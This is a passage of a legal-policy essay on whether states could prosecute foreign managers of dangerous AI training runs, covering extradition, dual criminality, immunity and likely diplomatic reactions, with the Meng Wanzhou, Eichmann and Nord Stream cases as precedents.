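The arrest of Meng Wanzhou shows how slow the next stage can be. Meng was the chief financial officer of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and the daughter of its founder. American prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC, a British bank, about Huawei's control of a company that did business in Iran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution* (2021) lists the charges as bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit both. The case therefore did not test the protective principle, but it involved a foreign executive, a strategic industry and a reluctant home government.

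A New York court issued a warrant for Meng's arrest on 22 August 2018, according to a timeline by the Canadian broadcaster Global News. Canadian police arrested her on 1 December as she changed planes in Vancouver. *Huawei's Meng Wanzhou Released to China After Entering into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2022) describes what followed. Canada allowed the extradition case to proceed on 1 March 2019. The hearings ended in August 2021, and the judge planned to rule in October. But on 24 September Meng reached an agreement with the American prosecutors. She accepted a statement of facts while pleading not guilty, and the prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the charges in December 2022 if she kept to the terms. Canada released her the same day.

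She had spent 1,028 days, or nearly 34 months, on bail or in custody without a ruling on whether Canada could extradite her. In that time, the developer in the earlier example could have completed five six-month runs and been well into a sixth. A run begun on the day of her arrest would have ended around 1 June 2019, three months after Canada let the case proceed.

Some extraditions are much faster, especially when the defendant consents, but the managers of a company that owns 160,000 advanced chips could afford to contest everything, as Meng could. Even an immediate arrest might not stop the run, because the managers' colleagues could continue it. An arrest might seriously delay the run if the developer depended on one person, but large companies seldom do.

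Meng's arrest had serious consequences for Canada. Nine days afterwards, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and later charged them with espionage. A Chinese court sentenced Spavor to eleven years in prison. China held both men for more than 1,000 days and released them immediately after Meng's return. It also let two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, leave the country. It had kept them there since June 2018 because the authorities wanted their father in a fraud case. According to press reports, President Xi had agreed to release the siblings just before Meng's arrest, and the arrest ended that agreement. The American government denied any link between Meng's release and that of the two Canadians.

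If the claimant asked a third country to arrest an AI executive who was changing planes there, that country would know this history and might prefer to let him leave.

The prosecution did produce a statement of facts from Meng that American prosecutors could use in their case against Huawei itself, and a similar statement from an AI manager could be valuable evidence against a developer. The threat of arrest may also keep managers from travelling to meet customers or recruit researchers, and make investors nervous. But Huawei's commercial losses came largely from American restrictions on its supplies. A claimant state that makes something the data centre needs, such as replacement chips, could probably do more to slow a run by restricting those exports than by pursuing the managers.

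### Dual criminality

Extradition usually requires dual criminality: the conduct must be a crime in both the requesting state and the state that holds the accused. The protective principle has no such requirement, so a government can have a valid law against conduct abroad and still fail to get anyone extradited for breaking it. Ryngaert notes that states can use dual criminality to limit the effect of other countries' extraterritorial security laws.

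Meng also relied on double criminality. Lim (2020), in *Canadian Judge Dismisses Meng Wanzhou's Application to End Extradition Hearings*, explains that Canada had no similar sanctions against Iran. Meng therefore argued that the same lie to a bank in Canada could not have caused it any loss and so was not fraud. Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes rejected the argument on 27 May 2020, nearly 18 months after the arrest. Fraud in Canada requires dishonesty and a loss or risk of loss, and the judge held that she could consider American sanctions as background explaining why HSBC was at risk. WorldECR's *Meng loses first hurdle of extradition case on 'double-criminality' argument* quotes her view that such sanctions were not "fundamentally contrary to Canadian values" in the way that slavery laws would be.

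The ruling would give the claimant state only limited help. Meng was accused of lying to a bank, which is also a crime in Canada, and the foreign sanctions only explained why the lie was dangerous. In a prosecution for dangerous training, the foreign ban would itself create the crime. Without the ban, the managers would only have run a large number of computers, which is legal almost everywhere. A court in a country with no similar ban would therefore probably refuse to extradite them.

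Prosecutors could look for a more familiar offence, such as recklessly endangering others, which some countries punish even if nobody gets hurt. A court there might accept that a sufficiently dangerous run was the same kind of conduct. Holmes had to take the American allegations as true when she ruled on dual criminality. A judge who did the same in an AI case would assume that the danger the claimant alleged was real and leave the disputed forecasts for trial.

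Prosecutors could instead charge the managers with lying to investors about safety tests. But under the rule of speciality, a common term of extradition treaties, a state may generally try a person only for the offences for which the other state surrendered him. The claimant state could therefore extradite a manager on a fraud charge and then be unable to try him for dangerous training.

The relocated run would pose far less difficulty if the arresting country also banned runs of that size. The requesting state could rely on ordinary hacking laws to charge an intrusion, if it could prove intent. A charge of continuing the run without adequate controls would still need an equivalent offence in local law.

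### Political offences, fair trials and nationals

Most extradition treaties also let a state refuse to surrender someone for a political offence. Courts usually treat treason, sedition and espionage as purely political, because they are crimes against the state. Courts may also treat an ordinary crime, such as murder, as political if it was closely connected with a political struggle.

To establish jurisdiction, the claimant state has to argue that the run was an attack on the state or its essential interests. The more successful that argument is, the more the charge resembles a purely political offence. Prosecutors could answer that the political offence exception exists to protect rebels and dissidents, whereas these managers were trying to make money and endangered the public. That answer is good for a commercial run with strong evidence of danger, but it would be much weaker if the statute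 punished harm to "national security" in general terms, or if the defendant had published research that embarrassed the government.

Many treaties also let a country refuse a request whose real purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions or nationality. A government that had charged only the employees of one rival country's companies would struggle to answer this objection, and to pass the tests for abuse.

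Courts may also refuse to extradite. Resar reports that in 2023 Italy's highest court refused to extradite a Chinese national to China because he might face an unjust criminal process. European governments have also long debated whether they may extradite people who could face the death penalty in the United States. Resar hopes that courts deciding on extradition will come to weigh excessive claims of jurisdiction in the same way. Meng's lawyers argued that the United States had no jurisdiction under international law, but the case ended before the judge ruled on that argument.

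The host state's law may forbid it to surrender its own citizens, as Russia's constitution and China's extradition law do. The United States can extradite Americans, so such bans would not protect every developer equally. They also don't automatically protect a manager arrested in a third country, as Meng Wanzhou was in Canada.

Some treaties require a state that refuses extradition to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Ryngaert doubts that customary law imposes a general duty to do so, so the claimant would normally need a treaty that covered AI training. A few countries, including Austria and the Netherlands, also allow their courts to try a foreigner for a crime committed elsewhere when they cannot extradite him for reasons unrelated to the crime. Dual criminality still applies, so a third country could try the managers of the relocated run under a ban that it shared with the host,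 but no country could use this power against a run that the host permitted.

### Trial in absence and property at home

If nobody will hand over the managers, the claimant state might try them in their absence. American federal courts cannot do this, because the defendant must be physically present when the trial begins, but some other countries allow it. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in shooting down flight MH17 over Ukraine. It sentenced them to life in prison, though none of them was in Dutch custody. Ryngaert notes that the Netherlands relied on an agreement with Ukraine for jurisdiction over the killing of the victims who were not Dutch.

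A trial in absentia can produce a public account of the evidence, but it leaves the defendants free and would not affect the computers. Many countries will not extradite a person convicted in absentia unless he can have a new trial. If the claimant state also accepted Article 12 of the Harvard draft, it could not hold such a trial.

Even a defendant who appears in court may struggle to get evidence from abroad. Farbiarz's *Accuracy and Adjudication* (2016) points out that American criminal law often applies abroad, but American courts can almost never compel witnesses to travel from other countries. He argues that this increases the risk of convicting innocent people, and that prosecutors should use their evidence treaties to gather material for the defence too. The concern is serious for AI because the engineers and regulators who could explain why a run was safe would mostly be in the host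 state.

The claimant state has more power over property. It can freeze a developer's bank accounts or seize its shares if they are on its territory, and a court can collect a fine from those assets. It can also forbid its own banks and companies to deal with the developer. These measures work quickly, and they may deter a company that depends on foreign capital more than a distant trial would. But a government should not take the property of every investor who owns a few shares, and its courts may require a conviction before they confiscate anything permanently. The isolated developer has no property in the claimant state to freeze or seize.

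### Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, was living in Argentina after the war. Without Argentina's consent, Israeli agents abducted him near Buenos Aires in May 1960 and flew him to Israel to stand trial.

Argentina took the matter to the UN Security Council. On 23 June the Council adopted *Question Relating to the Case of Adolf Eichmann* (1960), a resolution declaring that acts of this kind affect a state's sovereignty and could endanger international peace if repeated. The Council asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation" but did not tell it to return Eichmann, and noted people's concern that he should face justice. Eight members voted in favour, Poland and the Soviet Union abstained, and Argentina did not vote. In August the two governments announced that they considered the incident settled.

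According to the International Crimes Database's *Attorney General v. Adolf Eichmann*, the District Court in Jerusalem relied on two grounds of jurisdiction when it tried Eichmann in 1961. The first was universal jurisdiction, because his crimes were grave offences against international law. The second was the protective principle. The judges held that the attempt to exterminate the Jewish people was a "linking point" between Israel and Eichmann, and that his crimes concerned Israel's vital interests.

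The second ground is weaker because Israel did not exist until 1948, so Eichmann could not have intended to harm it. The court treated an attack on a people as an attack on the state they later founded. A claimant state could cite this as evidence that courts will interpret the protective principle broadly when the harm is grave enough. But Eichmann chose his victims because they were Jews, and the managers of a training run have not singled out any people. In the text reproduced by PHDN, a website on Holocaust history, the judges quoted the German scholar Georg Dahm, who wrote that criminal jurisdiction "is not a matter for everyone to exercise". The lawful training run has no link to the claimant state like the one between Eichmann's crimes and Israel, and the claimant state, unlike Israel, could not rely on universal jurisdiction instead.

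The court also held that the abduction did not deprive it of jurisdiction. The *Eichmann Appeals Judgement* (1962) records that most of the defence's legal arguments on appeal were that the trial violated international law. The Supreme Court rejected them on 29 May 1962, and Israel executed Eichmann soon afterwards.

American courts follow a similar rule, which Farbiarz traces to cases from 1886 and 1952. The Supreme Court applied it in 1992 to Humberto Álvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor whom people acting for the American government had abducted from Mexico. The trial judge later acquitted him. British judges take the opposite view, and in 1993 the House of Lords held that a court may stop a prosecution when officials have ignored extradition procedures to bring the defendant to Britain.

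A government that kidnapped an AI manager abroad would therefore violate the host state's sovereignty, even if its statute was valid and its courts would try him regardless of how he was brought there. The government also should not expect the patience that other countries showed Israel after it captured Adolf Eichmann, whose crimes almost everyone condemned.

### Officials and state-run projects

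Immunity can prevent a prosecution even when a state is able to arrest the defendant. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are immune from foreign criminal courts while in office, whatever the charge. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that Belgium had broken this rule merely by issuing and circulating an arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister. A state claiming jurisdiction could therefore break international law by issuing a warrant for a sitting president who ordered a training run, even if no one made an arrest.

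Lower officials have a narrower immunity, which covers their official acts and continues after they leave office. Governments disagree about exceptions for crimes such as torture and genocide, but nobody has proposed one for training a model. A soldier who supervised a training run in their own country would have a strong claim to this immunity. The claim would be stronger than a spy's, because states regularly prosecute foreign spies they catch on their own territory.

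It is less clear whether a state-owned company would be immune. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the main US statute on foreign states' immunity did not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from criminal charges over sanctions on Iran. It left open whether older, judge-made rules might. A company that trains models only for the army looks much more like part of the government than one that sells access to its models commercially. A host state could try to protect a private developer by taking over the project and making its managers officials, although courts might not extend immunity to what the managers had done beforehand.

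### Acting inside the host state

A government that cannot wait for an arrest may look for a legal basis to stop the training run directly, but the protective principle does not provide one. International law has separate justifications for acting against another state, and each has requirements that an indictment does not satisfy.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. The claimant would have to show that the host state had broken an obligation, for example by knowingly letting its territory be used to harm other countries. The managers' breach of the claimant's statute would not be enough, because the host has no duty to enforce that statute. A countermeasure must be proportionate and may not involve force. The claimant might suspend a trade agreement or, more controversially, disrupt the run with a cyber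 operation.

The claimant can plead necessity even if the host state has breached no obligation. If the claimant met the conditions in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles, necessity might excuse a limited intrusion into the data centre, but not force that the United Nations Charter forbids. Self-defence can justify force, but on any ordinary reading a commercial training run is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one.

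Some strategists have proposed that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A government that carried out such a threat would need one of these justifications whether or not it had indicted anyone.

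## Predicting how other states would respond

A state claiming jurisdiction depends on other governments for arrests, extradition and much of the evidence, so it needs some idea of how they would react before it charges anyone. Because there is no earlier claim over AI training, an adviser has to predict the reaction from how governments responded to other claims of jurisdiction over people abroad and from what they now say about AI.

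### Two statements on Hong Kong

On 30 June 2020, the day China's legislature passed the Hong Kong National Security Law, Cuba read a statement at the UN Human Rights Council for 53 states that backed China, and Britain read one for 27 critics, according to Axios' *The 53 countries supporting China's crackdown on Hong Kong* (2020). Resar cites a count of more than 70 supporters by mid-July.

Few of these governments can have been thinking about Article 38, which applies the law to foreigners abroad. Hong Kong Free Press' *A calculated weapon of repression* (2020) reports that the law's details came out only late that night. Resar quotes Cambodia's deputy prime minister as saying that China had "full legal rights" to make the law, but the interview took place a month before the law passed.

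Supporters of China's Hong Kong national security law argued that the power to make such laws belongs to each state and is not a human rights issue, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Fifty-three countries support China’s new Hong Kong ‘national security’ law* (2020). Hong Kong Free Press' *China must reconsider Hong Kong security law, 27 countries tell United Nations* (2020) reports that the critics, who included France, Germany and Japan, objected to the law's effect on human rights and to Beijing's failure to involve Hong Kong's people and legislature. Neither argument addresses when a state may punish foreigners for what they do in their own countries. In a dispute over AI, the claimant state could use the supporters' argument to defend legislating for its own security, and the host state could use it to defend its decision to allow the run.

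Politics explains the split better than legal doctrine does. GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* found that the critics were mostly democracies, and that most supporters either owed China a lot of money or were relatively authoritarian. There were exceptions, and some governments probably agreed with China on principle. According to the United States Institute of Peace, China had been building support at the UN for the view that each state may choose its own model of government and approach to human rights.

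The United States and Britain later suspended their extradition agreements with Hong Kong. Resar lists other states that kept theirs, including Portugal, the Czech Republic, South Korea, India and Singapore, and suggests that China's legal defence of the law may explain why. A simpler explanation is that a government can keep a treaty to extradite people for ordinary crimes such as fraud and still refuse a request over political speech.

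In March 2025 the United States sanctioned six Chinese and Hong Kong officials, citing the use of Hong Kong's national security law against activists abroad, some of whom lived in America. It had already sanctioned officials in 2020 for undermining Hong Kong's autonomy, so Article 38 was never its only complaint, but the warrants for people living in the United States gave it a new reason to object.

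### Two pipelines

European objections to American sanctions on Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, relied more on law. In December 2019 Congress authorised sanctions on companies whose ships laid the pipe. Germany's government called this interference in its internal affairs, and in July 2020 the European Union's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, said the EU considered applying sanctions extraterritorially to be contrary to international law. Poland and Ukraine, which thought the pipeline would strengthen Russia's hold over them, supported the sanctions.

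The legal protest did not prevent delays to the project. Allseas, the Swiss-based contractor, stopped work almost as soon as the sanctions became law, and Russian ships finished the pipeline only in September 2021. Many European companies likewise left Iran in 2018 rather than risk their American business, although EU law forbade them to comply with the American sanctions.

Germany halted approval of the Nord Stream 2 pipeline in February 2022, two days before Russia invaded Ukraine, and in 2025 the EU banned its own companies from transactions connected with the pipeline. The EU had largely accepted the American view of the danger, though not the earlier American claim of jurisdiction. A state that claims jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk may likewise win cooperation if it is right about the threat, even if other states never accept its legal argument.

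An older pipeline dispute produced a rare foreign ruling on the protective principle. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the ban was unlawful. A Dutch subsidiary, Sensor Nederland, cited the ban when it refused to deliver seismic equipment to a French buyer, which sued. The District Court in The Hague accepted that a state may act against conduct abroad that endangers its security, its creditworthiness or certain other interests. It held that these did not include the foreign policy interest behind the ban, and ordered Sensor to deliver. The administration lifted the restrictions in November.

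The Dutch court did not defer to another government's view of that government's interests, and foreign courts could treat an AI claim the same way. If the state claiming jurisdiction has described AI mainly as a contest for wealth and influence, foreign judges may decide that its prosecution serves foreign policy too.

### What governments say about AI

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would not stifle its growth, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also described AI as a race with China that the United States must win. He repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges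 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most useful statement for a lawyer came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, at the Security Council on 23 September. He said that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans, and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people." He was arguing against a global regulator, not setting out a theory of jurisdiction. But if an American statute punished foreigners for training models in their own countries, those countries would quote his words against it.

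China is more open to international rules. It would accept oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", which dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* interprets as a reference to the United States. China could support UN oversight and still oppose prosecutions by a single country, and it would probably see an American prosecution as another attempt at hegemony.

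France called the Security Council meeting, the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that France considers AI a matter for the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. The foreign ministers of France and Britain both wanted governments to do more. Britain's, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

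These views make Britain and France more likely to take a claimant state's evidence seriously, but neither has endorsed criminal jurisdiction over foreign developers. The EU would find it awkward to support a claim over a developer with no European business, because it has called American sanctions unlawful for their extraterritorial reach and has limited its own AI Act to models on the European market.

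### The American and Chinese dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

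Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

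None of this limits the size of a training run or gives either country a right to inspect the other's. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the agreement even defines an "incident". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in the same article that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

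If Chinese officials learned that an American developer was losing control of a model, they could raise it privately through the channel between the two governments and perhaps get an answer within hours. An indictment would take longer and would probably end the talks, so neither government seems likely to begin with criminal charges against the other's developers while the channel works.

### Countries that host the data centres

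On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because it thought smugglers might divert them to China. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that data centres outside the United States must also obtain an American licence by mid-February 2027 to keep supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, or face restrictions on future chips. The rule depends on American control over the chips, not on the protective principle, but it shows how host governments react when a powerful country tries to decide who may use the computers on their territory.

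Singapore and Malaysia mostly cooperated with American export controls on AI chips. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials make checks there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also promised action against companies that use Singapore to get around the controls. Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, much of which would be worth little without American chips.

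China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Two days later Xi met Trump as planned and both spoke warmly about relations between their countries, so public protest evidently does not stop governments from doing business.

### Three disputes

The table gives predictions for three possible disputes. These predictions are judgments based on this record, and a change of government or a serious accident could quickly make them wrong.

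| Dispute | The host state's likely response | Other states' likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A small state charges an American developer | Protest and refusal to extradite, with retaliation if anyone makes an arrest | Mostly silence |
| The United States charges the managers of a run in a third country | Practical help without accepting the legal claim, if the host depends on American chips | Retaliation by China if the managers are Chinese, and European protest if the evidence is weak |
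| A coalition charges the managers of a run that breaks a limit the host had accepted | Denial that the run breaks the limit | Cooperation by most members, unless the host is the United States or China |

### A small state against an American developer

If a country of five million people with no AI industry charged the managers of an AI training run in Texas, the United States would almost certainly reject its claim of jurisdiction. The United States imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in 2020 and 2025, partly because it denies that the court may try Americans without American consent. In December 2025 it barred a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four other Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Breton had helped write a regulation that based jurisdiction on access to the European market,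 a much more ordinary basis than the protective principle.

Other states would probably respond more severely if the small state enforced its statute. An unenforced statute might draw only a critical statement, whereas an arrest at an airport could lead to tariffs, visa bans or sanctions on the prosecutors. The developer could also withdraw its products from the country at little cost, because only about 0.06 percent of the world's population lives there.

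Most other governments would gain nothing by taking sides. Some might sympathise with the small state, particularly if the developer's agents had already entered its networks, but few would arrest an American executive on its behalf after seeing China retaliate against Canada for arresting Meng Wanzhou. China might welcome the embarrassment to the United States, but it would be unlikely to endorse the legal argument, because the same state could charge a Chinese company next.

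The small state might achieve more by quietly asking the developer for its test results and asking Washington to have the run examined, while letting both know that charges were possible. American officials who would never accept a foreign prosecution might accept a request for information, since Kratsios told the Security Council that his government was already testing new models with the leading companies.

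### The United States against a run in a third country

In a similar case in 2026, a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand, after its Kimi K3 model almost matched the leading American ones. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that China's government objected to the allegations. The Americans complained about the chips, and the November rule took the same approach. Nobody seems to have suggested that training the model was itself a crime.

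The United States would probably do the same again, because a host that needs American chips will usually cooperate without any argument about jurisdiction. The protective principle would matter more if the data centre used Chinese chips, because the host would then have less reason to help and might also fear China more than the United States.

If American prosecutors charged Chinese managers, China would very likely retaliate. Chip restrictions mainly threaten profits, but a prosecution could send Chinese citizens to prison, and Beijing would again be under pressure to get them back. China could respond with its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which applies abroad and which Resar describes as combining blocking, retaliatory and proactive sanctions. Chinese scholars defend the law's reach under the protective principle.

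The Trump administration would also have a credibility problem. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for new guardrails on AI, Trump called warnings that AI threatened human existence "a hoax". If his administration then prosecuted foreigners for creating an existential threat, it would have to explain what had changed. Strong new evidence might be enough, especially if American officials had stopped a similar run at home. Without such evidence, other governments would probably conclude that the United States wanted to win the AI race.

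Some host states might pass similar laws of their own. Resar expects this from governments that worry about their citizens breaking a powerful country's rules. Singapore or Malaysia might prefer a domestic licence for large training runs to repeated American demands, and a local law would solve the dual criminality problem. But the law would then exist because of American pressure, which is what critics of extraterritorial laws fear.

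### A coalition against a host that broke a shared limit

Suppose 40 states, including the host, agree to ban training runs above a certain size, and the host then lets a company exceed the limit. Having agreed to the limit, the host would more likely dispute the facts than object that the limit was foreign to it. It could claim that the coalition had miscounted the chips, or that the run was really several smaller ones. Inspectors might be able to settle such a dispute.

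Most members would probably cooperate, because ignoring the breach would make their own restraint look foolish, but they might not begin with criminal charges. When Iran ignored the Security Council's demand to stop enriching uranium, the Council voted unanimously in 2006 and 2007 to require every state to freeze the assets of named companies and people, including nuclear scientists. States did not generally try to prosecute those scientists for enriching uranium.

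AI managers may be easier to charge, since they work for a private company and may have deceived their own government. A deceived host government might help the coalition or prosecute the managers itself. If the host had approved the run, the coalition's main complaint would be against that government, and charging the managers could look like a way to avoid a harder confrontation with it.

The prediction changes if the host is the United States or China. Coalition members that rely on American cloud services or Chinese trade would find reasons to wait for more evidence, and a coalition of 40 might soon have only 10 active members. States outside the agreement would probably stay silent unless one of their own companies was involved.

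### What a state exposes by making the claim

A government that relies on the protective principle gives other governments an argument to use against its own developers. American developers would be obvious targets. According to The Straits Times, China has already expressed concern that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model could be used against Chinese interests. If American prosecutors charged the managers of a Chinese training run, Chinese prosecutors could cite Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's own "Critical" label for Astra, and they would not have to persuade an American judge. A Chinese warrant could also make travel risky for American managers well beyond China, through the extradition networks among authoritarian states that scholars cited by Resar have tracked.

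Governments have faced a similar choice over hacking. The African Union's strict rule against entering foreign networks protects a state from foreign hacking but also limits its own spies. Kurosaki argues that Britain and the United States have avoided the rule at least partly for that reason, and that this now leaves their AI systems with little legal protection, just as they have begun to call those systems vital to national security.

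Countries without frontier developers would probably favor a broad protective principle, since it would protect them without exposing any developers of their own to foreign jurisdiction. But with no developers in their territory, they would also be the least able to enforce it. Countries with many developers would probably oppose it.

Reciprocity can also show that a claim is sincere. Other governments would more readily believe that the United States fears catastrophic AI risk if it accepted foreign inspections of its own training runs and told its courts to recognise foreign charges under the same test.

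### How protest and silence make law

A new rule of customary international law requires both state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits or requires what a state does. A prosecution would count as state practice, and the prosecuting state's public defence of it would be evidence of *opinio juris*. Protests from other governments would weaken the case for a new rule. Their silence might strengthen it, but under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, silence can be evidence only if states were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

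A government that says nothing when a small state charges an American may approve of the claim of jurisdiction, fear angering the United States or have no opinion. Malaysia's compliance with the chip rule is little evidence of its view of the protective principle, because the United States did not invoke that principle. For a similar reason, the backing of 53 states for China's security law is poor evidence of their views on Article 38. Silence from a country whose own data centre was the target would be much stronger evidence of acceptance, because that country would have a strong reason to object.

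Kurosaki points out that a customary rule needs consistent practice that includes the states whose interests are specially affected, not just majority support. For frontier training, these are probably the United States, China and the countries that host large data centres, so a rule they objected to would be doubtful even if 150 other governments supported it.

He also draws on the *Nicaragua* judgment to explain why a secret breach does less damage to a rule than an open claim to be acting lawfully. A government that secretly sabotages a foreign training run and denies it leaves the existing rules intact, but one that indicts the managers and publishes a legal defence invites other states to accept or reject a new rule. Governments that dislike the new rule would be wise to object early, because a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming may remain exempt from it.

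Canada's treatment of Arctic shipping shows how a disputed claim can become law. In 1970 its parliament passed an act that imposed pollution rules on foreign ships up to 100 nautical miles from its Arctic coast. The act was preventive, since no tanker had yet caused a disaster there, and the shipowners it affected meant Canada no harm. The United States protested, partly because it feared that other countries would copy the claim. Canada withdrew its consent to have the International Court of Justice decide disputes about the act. Yet in 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states the power to make similar, non-discriminatory rules for ice-covered waters.

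This is encouraging for a claimant state, but the ships came close to Canada's coast, while the data centre is inside another country. Canada's claim also became secure only after twelve years, when other governments had negotiated its limits. A prosecution for dangerous training might similarly start talks about a shared rule, but the first defendants could spend years in prison before governments agreed on one.

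### A treaty or a Security Council resolution

A treaty would most clearly change how its members respond. If they had agreed to criminalize training runs above a limit and to extradite or prosecute offenders, an arrest would fulfill a commitment the host country had made rather than override its policy. Governments outside the treaty could still protest, so a developer might move to one of their countries.

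The Security Council can bind every UN member with a single resolution. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 similarly required them to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. A resolution on AI could require every state to ban certain training runs on its own territory and to help others investigate them. Host states could then no longer say that their law allowed the run, and a court deciding on extradition would usually find a matching local offence.

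Such a resolution would mainly require each host state to enforce the limit at home. It would not automatically let every state prosecute every foreign developer. But if a host state refused to enforce the limit, it would breach its obligations under the UN Charter, and a foreign prosecution would look like help in enforcing a common rule. Most governments would then have a reason to cooperate, whatever they thought of the state claiming jurisdiction.

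Security Council Resolution 1540 defines a "non-State actor" as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If diplomats copied that definition into a resolution on AI training, a company with a government licence might argue that the resolution did not cover it. The resolution would mainly ban training that no government had approved, leaving out lawful and military runs. The permanent members might accept it because it would not restrict their own laboratories.

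A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. In late 2026 the prospects look poor. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which comes close to promising a veto of any binding limit. A narrower resolution that required states to report incidents or to keep dangerous models from terrorists would have a better chance, because the American and Chinese governments already say they want to reduce such risks. A catastrophe, or an obvious near miss, could change votes quickly, as the September 11 attacks did in 2001.
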